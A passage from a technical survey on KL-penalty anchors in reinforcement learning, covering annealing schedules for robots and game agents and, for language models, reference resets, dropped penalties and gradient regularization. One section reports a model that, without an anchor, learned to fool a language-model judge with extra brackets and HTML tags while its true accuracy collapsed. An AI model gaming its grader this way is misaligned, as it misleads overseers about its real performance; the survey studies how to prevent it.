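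Releasing the anchor too slowly may be worse than never having one. The learner whose anchor weight fell from 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames finished at 50.3, 1.6 points below the unanchored learner, even though it trained without any penalty for the last 6 billion frames. The unanchored learner needed about 4.9 billion frames to climb from 40 to 50, so a learner held near 40 for most of its first 4 billion frames would have had little time to catch up. The 1.6-point gap could be chance, since each score comes from the best three agents in one population, but the 10-point gap between the slow schedule and the best one is less likely to be chance.

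The final scores follow total anchoring fairly closely. Doubling the starting weight and halving the duration barely changed the score (60.8 versus 60.5). Six annealed schedules are too few to establish a rule, and the best total amount of anchoring would change with the reward scale. Still, a developer who needs a stronger anchor at the start has some reason to phase it out sooner.

The automatic method was population-based training, in which many agents train in parallel. Each agent occasionally compares itself with another, copies the other's network and settings if that agent is clearly better, and then randomly varies the settings. By about 2 billion frames, this process had reduced the anchor weight almost to zero. Schmitt and colleagues consider the result nearly as good as the best hand-set schedule's. It was 3.9 points lower but required no search over schedules. The method selects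 agents by their current scores, which probably gave it little guidance while every anchored learner was scoring about 40.

With a separate expert teacher for each task, the learner reached 73.8. One of these teachers had failed to learn its task, laser tag against a single opponent, where rewards were very rare. The automatic method quickly cut that teacher's weight to zero, and the learner still mastered the task by using skills from the teacher for an easier version with three opponents. For most teachers, though, separate weights were only negligibly better than one shared weight.

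### Skills that pay off late

Some skills earn no reward until late in a task, and a learner can lose them before it discovers their value. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained the Minecraft agent mentioned earlier, which plays with a mouse and keyboard. They first trained it to imitate players in about 70,000 hours of online video, then in videos of the game's opening minutes. Next, they rewarded it for collecting each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent had 10 minutes to make this tool, which usually takes skilled players more than 20 minutes.

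During practice, a forward KL penalty discouraged the agent from drifting away from the frozen clone. Forward KL suits this purpose because it penalizes forgetting. The penalty's weight started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each iteration, which halves it about every 1,400 iterations. Baker and colleagues had found that a high weight kept the agent from pursuing the reward and a low weight failed to protect its skills, so they started high and let the weight decay.

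Baker and colleagues report that progress stalled after 100,000 episodes in the run without the penalty. The main experiment ran for about 1.3 million episodes. Without the penalty, the agent collected logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables but got no further, probably because it forgot how to make a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to chop trees. Poyarkov and colleagues describe this run as a collapse, which is stronger than what Baker and colleagues report.

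The anchored and unanchored agents also differed in learning rate. At the standard rate, the unanchored agent did not learn to collect logs, so the researchers tried five other rates and used the best one, which was about a seventh of the standard. They suspect that the penalty makes large updates safe early on, when the estimates of future reward are still poor. Each result comes from a single training run.

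The anchored agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, while people given the same goal and the same 10 minutes did so in 57%. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people, but made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5%, compared with 12%. People who found diamonds usually went on to make the pickaxe, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The agent had surpassed people at the early steps but not the last one, so a schedule based on its average success could have removed the anchor while it still had something to learn from people.

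An anchor can preserve only skills the clone has. When the researchers skipped the extra cloning on early-game videos, the agent learned to build furnaces but never to smelt iron, and its reward reached about 13 instead of 25. They think the original clone smelted iron too rarely for practice to reinforce it.

### Releasing the anchor after the early danger

*ANCHOR* studies agents that first learn from recorded data and then practice for 400,000 steps without access to the recordings. Its six main tasks are simulated. In two, a four-legged robot crosses a maze; in two, an arm operates kitchen appliances; and in two, a robotic hand opens a door or turns a pen. The starting policy learned from recorded rewards as well as actions, so it is not a pure clone of the recorded behavior.

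Practice often begins with a collapse. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, is reliable only near the recorded behavior, and the policy soon moves beyond it. The method therefore penalizes the reverse KL divergence from the starting policy, with a weight that falls in a straight line:

$$\beta_t=\beta_0\,\max\!\left(1-\frac{t}{T_{\mathrm{KL}}},\,0\right)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the starting weight and $T_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the step at which the anchor disappears. With $\beta_0 = 1$ and $T_{\mathrm{KL}} = 160{,}000$, the weight is 0.75 at step 40,000 and 0.5 at step 80,000. For each task, the researchers chose the best of three starting weights (0.2, 0.4 and 1) and three durations (40,000, 80,000 and 160,000 steps). They also sharply reduced or removed the critic's built-in pessimism about unrecorded actions, because it can also keep a learner near old behavior.

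Averaged over the six tasks, success rose from 46% at the start of practice to 96% at the end. The best competing method reached 84%. In the first 100,000 steps, success fell by as much as 12 percentage points on average, while the competing methods fell by 24 to 47 points. Those methods also treat the critic differently, so a test on one kitchen task is better evidence about the anchor itself. When the researchers removed only the anchor, the early drop grew from 3 points to 57.

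The anchor may have delayed some of the drops. In that kitchen task, the largest drop was 3 points in the first 100,000 steps and 22 points over the whole run. In the other, it was 6 points and then 15. The additional drops came while the anchor was fading or after it was gone. The standard errors are about 10 points, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The straight-line schedule could contribute to a late drop, because equal cuts in the weight do not have equal effects on behavior. In the earlier three-action example, about 90% of the reward gained by lowering the weight from 1 to 0.05 comes after the weight falls below 0.2. A straight line from 1 to 0 over 160,000 steps reaches 0.2 at step 128,000 and 0.05 at step 152,000, so a learner that kept up with the optimum would make most of the change in those 24,000 steps. A schedule that reached 0.05 at the same time by shrinking the weight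 by a constant percentage, as in the Minecraft experiment, would spread that change over about 70,000 steps. The weight would never reach zero under that schedule, so the developer would have to choose a cutoff.

### Fixed, annealed and absent anchors

On three tasks, the researchers compared the annealed anchor with one held at its starting weight and with no anchor. Without an anchor, performance collapsed early on all three tasks. The fixed anchor reduced the collapse but could limit final performance, especially when the starting policy was not very good.

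A related experiment replaced the KL penalty with an imitation loss on the recorded actions, at a weight of 10. In a kitchen task, the agent finished at 57% with the weight held constant and at 99% with the weight annealed to zero. In the pen task, the figures were 93% and 98%, but the early drop was smaller with the constant weight (7 points compared with 15). A developer who cannot tolerate an early failure might reasonably accept the lower final score. The experiment kept the recordings available for the imitation loss, so it is not an exact test of the main method.

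### What the regret bound implies

*ANCHOR* includes a bound on *regret*, the total shortfall from the best possible policy, summed over all steps. Training has an anchored phase of $T_1$ steps and an unanchored phase of $T_2$ steps:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T\;\le\;T_1\,\Delta_{\mathrm{off}}\;+\;C\sum_{t=1}^{T_1}\sqrt{\delta_t}\;+\;\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{base}}(T_2)$$

- $T_1\Delta_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the cost of staying near the starting policy. $\Delta_{\mathrm{off}}$ is the gap in performance between the starting policy and the best one, and the learner can pay it on every anchored step.
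- $C\sum\sqrt{\delta_t}$ allows for damage from departing from the starting policy during the anchored phase. $\delta_t$ is the largest KL divergence permitted at step $t$, and $C$ depends on the task. Permitting four times the divergence doubles this term.
- $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{base}}(T_2)$ is the shortfall of ordinary, unanchored training after the release.

The proof splits the learner's shortfall at each anchored step into the starting policy's shortfall plus the difference between the two policies. A small divergence allows only a small change in action probabilities. The proof assumes that this causes a proportionally small change in the situations the agent visits, so performance can't change much. The same reasoning limits how much the critic's average error can grow as the learner moves away from the behavior the critic was trained on.

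If the best policy always succeeds, the first term grows by 0.1 per step with a starting policy that succeeds 90% of the time, and by 0.7 with one that succeeds 30% of the time. A developer can therefore keep the stronger starting policy seven times as long for the same increase in that term. The schedules that worked best only partly fit this pattern. The door task had the weakest starting policy (26%) and the shortest release, 40,000 steps. A kitchen task with a starting policy at 70% had a release of 160,000 steps. But the pen task, at 69%, had the same 80,000-step release as the two mazes, where the starting policies succeeded only about 30% of the time.

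The bound also suggests when an anchor is worth using. Suppose an unanchored learner's success rate drops to zero for its first $T_1$ steps, while an anchored learner stays at the starting policy's success rate, and both perform equally well afterward. The anchor's benefit is $T_1$ times the starting policy's success rate, which is zero if that policy never succeeds.

The bound can't show a developer the best time to release the anchor, because its middle term counts every departure as a possible loss, even one that improves performance. A penalty also only discourages divergence, so the learner may not stay within $\delta_t$. The researchers therefore present the bound as an interpretation of their method, not a guarantee of convergence.

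### When the starting policy is poor

The experiments are consistent with the bound about weak starting policies. In the pen task and one kitchen task, the researchers started from saved policies of different quality, with three training runs each. The anchor greatly reduced the early drop when the starting policy was good, but reduced it less when the policy was poor. In the door task, success fell to zero at some point under every method, though the anchored method still finished at 100%.

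Three harder tasks show where anchoring stops helping:

- In a kitchen task where the starting policy almost never succeeded, the researchers set the anchor weight to zero. The agent still learned, about as well as two competing methods.
- In a task where a hand had to pick up an object and move it, the starting policy was equally poor. No method made meaningful progress, with the anchor again switched off.
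- In a larger maze, they annealed the anchor over all 400,000 steps, and the agent finished below its starting level. Keeping both the anchor and the critic's pessimism constant gave higher success during much of the run, but not a significantly better final result.

The problem in the larger maze was exploration. The agent received a reward only at the goal, and staying close to a policy that rarely reached it did not help the agent find new routes.

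### Correcting a frozen policy

In *residual reinforcement learning*, the demonstrators' policy keeps proposing actions, and the learner only adjusts them. In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) cloned a policy and froze it. At each step, a small second network receives the robot's observations and the frozen policy's proposed action, then adds a correction. A critic scores the corrected action. The developer limits the size of the correction directly, so the method needs no KL penalty and works with any kind of cloned policy.

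The researchers tested the method on a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands. The cloned policy put a woolly ball into a container in 14% of attempts. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, the corrected policy succeeded in 64%. In a harder task, one hand passed a soft package to the other, which put it in a container. Success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 practice attempts, or about 76 minutes of data. To guard against biased scoring and changes in lighting, the evaluators ran both policies from the same starting positions without knowing which one they were running.

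These counts are from practice, and Ankile and colleagues do not state how many test trials produced the percentages. If there were 25 per policy, for example, a measured rate of 64% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%. The improvements are large, but their exact size is uncertain.

The results also don't show that the robot beat its operators, because the demonstrations included only successful attempts and the text gives no success rate for the people who recorded them. RL-100 and Rollback, described earlier, are better evidence that a robot can surpass its operators through practice, but neither used an explicit KL penalty, so they provide little evidence about how to anneal an anchor.

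A frozen base policy limits what the robot can learn. Ankile and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot discover a fundamentally different strategy. They also consider the base a safety feature, because policies trained without it became faster but too aggressive for a real robot. They suggest training a new base to reproduce the corrected behavior and then learning further corrections on top, which would let the robot move away from its demonstrators in stages.

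### Stopping imitation while keeping the anchor

In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found a case where an imitation loss stops working as an anchor. Many methods keep training a cloned policy to imitate recorded actions during practice. If the original recordings are gone, the agent can only imitate its own recent actions. The loss then replaces the demonstrators' behavior with the agent's recent behavior, including its mistakes.

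One remedy is to stop using the imitation loss and freeze the cloned policy. In one version, the frozen policy proposes several actions, and the critic, which keeps learning, selects the one it rates highest. In another, a second network learns to choose highly rated actions but is penalized for differing from the frozen policy's proposals. Freezing improved average results for three algorithms across 35 simulated tasks, with three training runs per task.

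| When imitation stopped | Success at moving two cubes | Success at robot soccer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of practice | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never (1 million steps) | 40% | 19% |

Changing the weight of the imitation loss by a factor of ten in either direction did not prevent the collapse. Continued imitation also made performance collapse when the data were 300 recordings of six human operators of varying skill controlling a simulated arm, while freezing the clone let performance keep improving.

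The researchers stopped retraining the anchor but kept it in place. When they also removed the penalty that tied the second network to the frozen policy, success fell to zero, so the experiments are evidence against dropping the anchor.

The frozen policy must also represent several ways of acting, so that the critic has alternatives to choose from. When Islam and colleagues replaced it with a simple Gaussian, which has a single most likely action in each situation, performance stayed flat.

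Selection also limits the agent, because a critic that picks from $K$ proposals can raise the probability of any action by at most a factor of $K$. With 32 proposals, an action that the frozen policy takes once in 1,000 attempts can be chosen at most 3.2% of the time, however good it is. More proposals raise this limit but take more computing time. Islam and colleagues also expect that a large change in the environment would eventually require changing the frozen policy itself.

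### Cloning that leaves room to improve

A developer who knows that practice will follow can prepare for it during cloning. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, point out that ordinary cloning can rule out actions just because they are missing from a small sample. Suppose the demonstrators met a situation three times and chose the same one of ten possible actions each time. A clone that copies these frequencies gives that action a probability of 100% and the other nine zero. If it then practices using only its own attempts, it will never try the other nine, even if the demonstrators would sometimes have used them.

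If every pattern of demonstrator behavior is equally likely beforehand, the average over all the patterns that could have produced the data is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times that situation $s$ appears, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the demonstrators chose action $a$ there, and $A$ is the number of possible actions. With three observations, the familiar action gets 4/13, or 31%, and each of the others gets 7.7%. With 300 observations, the familiar action gets 97% and the others 0.3% each. The policy explores where the data are thin and imitates closely where they are plentiful.

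Wagenmaker and colleagues mix a small share of this policy into the ordinary clone. They prove that, before practice, the mixture has the same worst-case guarantee as the clone, up to a constant factor, and gives a useful probability to the actions the demonstrators would take. Adding random actions equally in all situations does not achieve both, because it disrupts behavior the clone already gets right.

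For robots, they train several networks on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. They then add noise to the demonstrated actions in proportion to that disagreement and train a policy to imitate the noisy data. They report that later training with several reinforcement learning methods gives better results, both in simulation and on a real arm. The method resembles Rudner and colleagues' remedy for overconfident anchors, since both make the policy less certain where demonstrations are scarce. It doesn't require an anchor, but a penalty toward such a policy would rule out fewer of the actions the learner may later need.

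### Anchoring diffusion policies

Many current robots use *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and turn it into a sequence of movements in many small steps. Developers can't easily compute the probability of the finished movement, so they can't compute its KL divergence from the anchor either. Chen, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *FDPP*, instead penalize the divergence at each denoising step. If the learner and the anchor use the same noise level $\sigma_k$ at step $k$, the total is

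$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_k-\mu_k^{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right]$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\mu_k^{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the learner's and the anchor's average outputs for the same noisy input. This sum is the divergence between the two complete denoising processes. Ignoring the intermediate steps can only reduce a divergence, so the sum is never smaller than the divergence between the finished movements.

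A given weight can therefore restrain a diffusion policy more than it would under an exact penalty. The sum also depends on the number of steps and their noise levels, and a mismatch at a low-noise step adds especially heavily to it. So a weight that worked for one diffusion policy may be far too strong for another with a different noise schedule.

Chen and colleagues also had a reason not to anneal the anchor to zero. Their reward came from people's preferences between pairs of images. It expressed a new preference, such as avoiding part of the workspace, but did not necessarily include the original task. The anchor kept the robot doing that task, and they report that it prevented overfitting to the new reward.

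For policies that generate actions by flow matching, a related method, *ANCHOR* penalizes the squared distance between the actions that the learner and the frozen policy produce from the same random input. With an annealed penalty of this kind, final success rose from 25% to 92% in a maze for a humanoid robot and from 8% to 40% in a soccer task. There was no final gain in two other tests, which used a different training algorithm.

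### Choosing a schedule

No one has compared all of these approaches on the same task, so the table gives only starting points for a branch test. The durations are especially hard to transfer. Releasing the anchor over 40% of training worked well in the kitchen tasks but was far too slow for the learner with the small teacher. All of these schedules also release the whole policy together, while the Q-filter decides separately for each demonstrated action.

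| Situation | What to do with the anchor | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can soon far exceed the anchor | Anneal to zero over the first 10–20% of training | Schmitt and colleagues; one population per schedule |
| Important skills earn reward only late in the task | Start with a strong forward penalty and shrink it by a small percentage per iteration | Baker and colleagues; one run per setting |
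| The starting policy is good, but early practice makes it collapse | Anneal over 10–40% of training, and watch for a second drop as the weight nears zero | *ANCHOR*; five runs per task |
| The starting policy almost never succeeds | Use no anchor, and work on exploration or collect better demonstrations | *ANCHOR*; three harder tasks |
| The original recordings are no longer available | Stop imitation at once, freeze the clone and let the critic choose among its proposals | Islam and colleagues; simulation only |
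| A physical robot must not make large, sudden changes | Freeze the clone and learn limited corrections | Ankile and colleagues; two real tasks |
| Demonstrations are scarce and practice will follow | Before practice, clone with extra variety where data are thin | Wagenmaker and colleagues; proofs, simulation and a real arm |
| The reward leaves out part of the task | Keep the weight above zero | Chen and colleagues; Cornelisse and colleagues for driving |

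## Keeping, resetting or dropping the reference policy in language models

The best way to treat the anchor depends on which kind of grader provides the language model's rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models on grade-school math questions with two graders. One grader was a program that compared the final answer with the correct one. The other was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that saw the correct answer and rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the trained models' true accuracy on new questions.

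| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No anchor | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Anchor weight 0.05 | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When the program graded answers, the smaller model scored 8 points lower with the anchor, and the larger one was hardly affected. When the language model judged them, the larger model's performance collapsed without an anchor. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell, because the model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The researchers did not tune the anchor weight for this test and ran the larger model only once per setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

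A reward network trained on human preferences needs an anchor for a similar reason. Its training examples usually come from the initial model, and its scores are unreliable for text unlike those examples. Ackermann and colleagues trained models of three sizes to follow general instructions, with a reward network as grader. Anchoring raised the models' win rates against reference answers from 13% to 17%, from 22% to 28% and from 44% to 53%.

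### Why many reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Several later projects built on *DAPO* (2025), the training recipe without a KL penalty mentioned earlier. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the usual argument for leaving the penalty out, which is that a model naturally moves away from its starting point as it learns to write long chains of reasoning, so a penalty would oppose a change the developer wants. Leaving it out also saves some computation, because the reference model no longer has to score every answer.

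DAPO still limits how much the learner changes in each round of training, using a method called *clipping*. *The Choice of Divergence* gives the upper limit as 28%, so once an update has made a token 28% more likely than it was at the start of the round, the objective stops rewarding further increases. A token with a probability of 1% therefore needs about 16 rounds to reach 50%. Clipping does not limit how much the learner can change over many rounds.

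DAPO's overall results are weak evidence about the penalty because the recipe also changed the clipping, the selection of questions, the averaging of the loss and the treatment of overlong answers when it removed the penalty. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training on very long answers, copied the removal along with two of the other changes, but copying them together doesn't test the effect of each one.

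Direct comparisons, such as the program-graded results above, more strongly support removing the anchor. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) also found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that raising the anchor weight consistently lowered test scores when a program checked the answers. But their main tests used weights of 0.05 and above, so they don't show that much weaker penalties are harmful. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a weight of 0.001, and NVIDIA used 0.0001, which are 50 and 500 times smaller than 0.05.

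Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. In November 2026, Matrenok and colleagues described leaving it out as common practice when rewards are checkable. GLM-4.5's developers present it as a model for agentic tasks as well as reasoning and coding, but omitting the penalty does not test its effect. The controlled comparisons in these papers use mathematics, code, puzzles and short written answers, so they are weak evidence about agents that take many steps with tools.

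NVIDIA's researchers think the argument for removing the penalty often applies to models that have only learned to predict text. They started from a model that could already write coherent chains of reasoning and found a small penalty kept its training more stable and its answers more varied. In a shorter comparison, the penalty, DAPO's looser clipping and a bonus for varied output each slowed the loss of variety. The researchers combined the penalty with the looser clipping.

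### Replacing the anchor during training

NVIDIA's method, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), keeps the penalty but changes the reference policy. The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason from a larger model's outputs. The training set contained about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, coding, science, logic and instruction following.

A fixed anchor caused problems as training went on. The algorithm rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same question, which keeps the reward signal at a similar scale, while the penalty can keep growing as the learner moves away. The researchers found that the penalty could come to dominate the loss, leaving smaller and smaller updates. A *reference reset* addresses this in several steps:

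1. Use the initial model as the anchor, with a small weight (0.0001 in this case).
2. During training, track the KL divergence, the variety and length of the answers, and scores on held-out questions.
3. When the scores fall or stop rising, or the divergence jumps, replace the anchor with a recent copy of the learner. This brings the penalty back to about zero.
4. Restart the optimizer. It keeps running averages of past gradients, and those averages still reflect the old anchor.
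5. Resume training, with new data or settings if needed, and repeat when progress stops again.

The full training had eight stages and took about 16,000 GPU-hours. When scores fell at the end of the first stage, the researchers reset the anchor and resumed with the same settings, and scores rose again. Later they added instruction-following data, penalized answers that never ended, temporarily doubled the number of attempts per question, and finally doubled the maximum answer length.

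By the end, average scores had risen by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 54.8 on logic puzzles and 18.1 on following instructions. (The paper's results section instead gives gains of 15.7 points in mathematics, 25.9 in science and 22.0 on following instructions.) Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required format. The initial model often failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in a box instead of between the requested tags.

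These gains come from the whole training recipe, not from resets alone. The most direct evidence for resets is that performance on competitive programming problems dropped sharply when the first stage continued without one, while the model kept improving after a reset. But each reset also restarts the optimizer, so this comparison changes two things. A run that restarted only the optimizer would show how much the new anchor contributed.

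### What the anchor represents after several resets

Suppose that training reaches the optimum before every reset. The exponential solution then applies repeatedly, with each stage's result serving as the next stage's anchor. After $k$ stages, the learner is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A single stage with the original anchor and a weight of $\beta/k$ would produce the same policy. In the earlier three-action example, the original anchor took the inferior action A 90% of the time and the best action C 1% of the time. The table shows four stages at a weight of 0.2.

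| Stage | Takes A | Takes C | Average reward | Nats from current anchor | Nats from original anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 10.4% | 0.565 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 0.792 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 93.3% | 0.969 | 0.34 | 4.06 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 0.05 | 4.53 |

A fixed anchor at this weight would have held the average reward at 0.565. With resets, the learner gets almost all of the available reward, and its divergence from the current anchor never exceeds 0.65 nats. But an anchor copied from the learner after stage 4 would take action A, the demonstrators' habit, only 0.4% of the time, so the penalty would now discourage a return to it.

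After several resets, the anchor is no longer a model of people, and it doesn't preserve human conventions or habits such as readable reasoning. The divergence reported by the training software can also mislead an auditor, because it returns to zero at every reset. To measure how far the learner has moved in total, a developer has to keep the original anchor and compute the divergence from it separately. In NVIDIA's case, even the original anchor was only partly a model of people, because it had learned to reason from another model's outputs.

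### Why resets can beat a falling weight

If resets only lowered the anchor weight, annealing the weight would be simpler. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether that is all resets do, using the Reddit summarization task from Stiennon and colleagues. A separate, larger reward network stood in for the true reward. It labeled the preferences used to train the proxy reward and judged the final summaries, so the researchers could measure both rewards exactly.

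They reset the reference policy on a fixed schedule, usually every 200 steps, instead of waiting for progress to stop. The table gives the share of comparisons that the model's summaries won against human-written ones.

| Model | Fixed anchor | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

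With the smallest Pythia model, they also kept the original anchor and divided its weight by the stage number. According to the exponential formula, this schedule has the same optimum as resetting the anchor at every stage. The falling weight did better than a fixed one but worse than resets, and no fixed weight they tried matched resets.

After 1,200 steps, a run with resets and a weight of 0.3 had about the same proxy reward as a run with no resets and a weight of 0.06, but a clearly higher true reward. The formula can't explain this because it describes only the policy at the end of training. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that each new anchor holds the learner near the good region it found in the previous stage, while a falling weight lets the learner leave that region.

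They also found that, within a stage, the reward rises quickly and the gradient becomes large just after the reset. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, and so do the proxy's errors on the learner's current answers. The next stage therefore starts where the proxy is more accurate. This suggests that developers should keep training for a while after the reward levels off before they reset. Longer stages did give better results, but they took more computation.

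Resets helped less on the general-instruction task. In three full runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the fixed anchor won 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% of comparisons, and resets won 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, so the averages were almost equal at 30.4% and 30.6%. Resets helped most when the reward network was most accurate. The evidence that resets beat a fixed anchor therefore comes mainly from the summarization task, and the evidence that they beat a falling weight comes from one model.

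### Penalizing steep rewards instead of distance

The same study proposes a replacement for the KL penalty, *gradient regularization*. It penalizes the size of the reward's gradient instead of the distance from an anchor:

$$\max_{\phi}\;J(\phi)-\gamma\,\big\lVert\nabla_{\phi}J(\phi)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the learner's parameters, $J$ is its expected proxy reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training toward parameters where small changes barely affect the reward. A policy with such parameters is less likely to rely on answers whose scores depend on tiny details.

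This should help if true quality changes gradually. Suppose two answers mean nearly the same thing but the proxy gives one of them a far higher score. At least one score must then be wrong. The paper turns this into a bound. Let the true rewards of similar answers differ by at most $m$, and let $p$ be the chance that two sampled answers are similar while their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, with $K>m$. The proxy's loss in predicting preferences then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

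$$2p\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(m)\big)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $p=0.1$, $m=0.5$ and $K=3$, the excess is at least 0.02, compared with a total loss of 0.69 for guessing at random. The part of the argument that links small gradients to smooth scores assumes continuous actions, so for language models it is mainly a motivation for the experiments.

To calculate the penalty, the program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients shows how steep the surroundings are. In one set of mathematics runs, the extra pass raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

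Gradient regularization outperformed the KL penalty in every reported comparison. On the mathematics questions, it reached 56.2% for the smaller model and 75.7% for the larger one when the program graded the answers. When the judge graded them, it reached 41.0% and 67.8%, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the anchored models. On general instructions, its win rates were 1.6 to 6.4 points higher than with a KL penalty. The instruction results are the fairer comparison because the researchers tuned both methods for that task but did not tune the strength of either for the mathematics task.

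A separate test on harder mathematics problems compared gradient regularization only with unpenalized training. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group improved. With gradient regularization, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. The unpenalized learner concentrated on easy questions even though its reward came from a reliable grader, a program that checked its answers.

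The method serves only one of the anchor's purposes, keeping the proxy reward accurate. It has no model of people, so it would not keep a simulated driver on the conventional side of the road. It could also fail if the proxy's scores are consistently wrong across a broad region, because a small gradient would then falsely indicate safety. Ackermann and colleagues did not encounter such a case.

### When the penalty only delays the decline

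NVIDIA's results suggest that a very weak penalty with occasional resets can keep long training stable. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a case where penalties up to 1,000 times as strong were not enough. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, peaked. They then used that version as the anchor and continued training with different penalty weights.

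Without a penalty, the score began to fall immediately, although the training reward kept rising. Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1.0 kept the score stable but prevented any improvement. Anchoring to the original model instead of the peak version made performance worsen quickly.

Training and testing used the same kind of answer check, so the grader was not at fault here. The learner had become too specialized in methods that solved the training questions but did not work on new ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the direction of the penalty. As they raised the penalty's weight, the reverse divergence fell sharply but the forward divergence fell much less. The learner still wrote answers that the anchor might have written, but it had lost many of the anchor's other ways of solving problems.

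*ARMOR* replaces the penalty with examples. For every question, the anchor also writes answers, and one correct answer joins the learner's own attempts in the training batch. The method then changes the clipping rule so that it applies to a mixture of the learner and the anchor. If the learner makes up a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, the highest probability that an update can usefully give a token is

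$$(1+\epsilon)\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}+\epsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the clipping limit and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the learner before the update. Suppose the learner gives a token a probability of 1% and the anchor gives it 20%. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.8$, ordinary clipping stops at 1.2%, while the new rule stops at 2.2%. The learner can therefore recover the anchor's good habits faster. The limit on decreases is also looser, so it can abandon the anchor's mistakes faster.

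Training from the peak with this method raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8%, and from 45.6% to 54.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers chose which version to report by its AIME 2024 score, which favors that benchmark. But scores on AIME 2025 also rose, from 15.2% to 18.1% for the first model and from 28.1% to 34.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. With a different training algorithm, the average gain was only 1.7 points, and scores on general knowledge and science fell slightly.

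Using only the anchor's answers prevented the decline but left the peak lower. Using only the new clipping rule raised the peak to more than 40% on AIME 2024, but performance later collapsed. Resetting the anchor every 80 to 160 steps gave a higher peak than keeping it fixed. The method could also recover a model that had already declined, but to a lower score than when training started from the peak.

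The NVIDIA and *ARMOR* experiments may have had different results because their training differed. NVIDIA trained a smaller model on several kinds of tasks, restarted the optimizer and changed the data and settings between stages. Huang and colleagues trained on one collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, which probably made overfitting easier. They in effect tested one reference reset followed by a penalty. Their result shows that a single reset may not be enough, but it doesn't test NVIDIA's whole method.

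### Penalties with the wrong gradient

An experiment can also find no benefit from an anchor because the software doesn't apply the penalty that the paper describes. Programs estimate the KL divergence from the learner's own samples, and three common formulas are

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}},\qquad k_2=\frac12\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

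On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ both equal the true divergence, and $k_3$ usually varies less. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of a quantity does not always give a good estimate of its gradient.

The clearest example is $k_1$. Subtracting it from the reward, as Stiennon and colleagues did, gives the correct gradient. Adding it to the loss and differentiating gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

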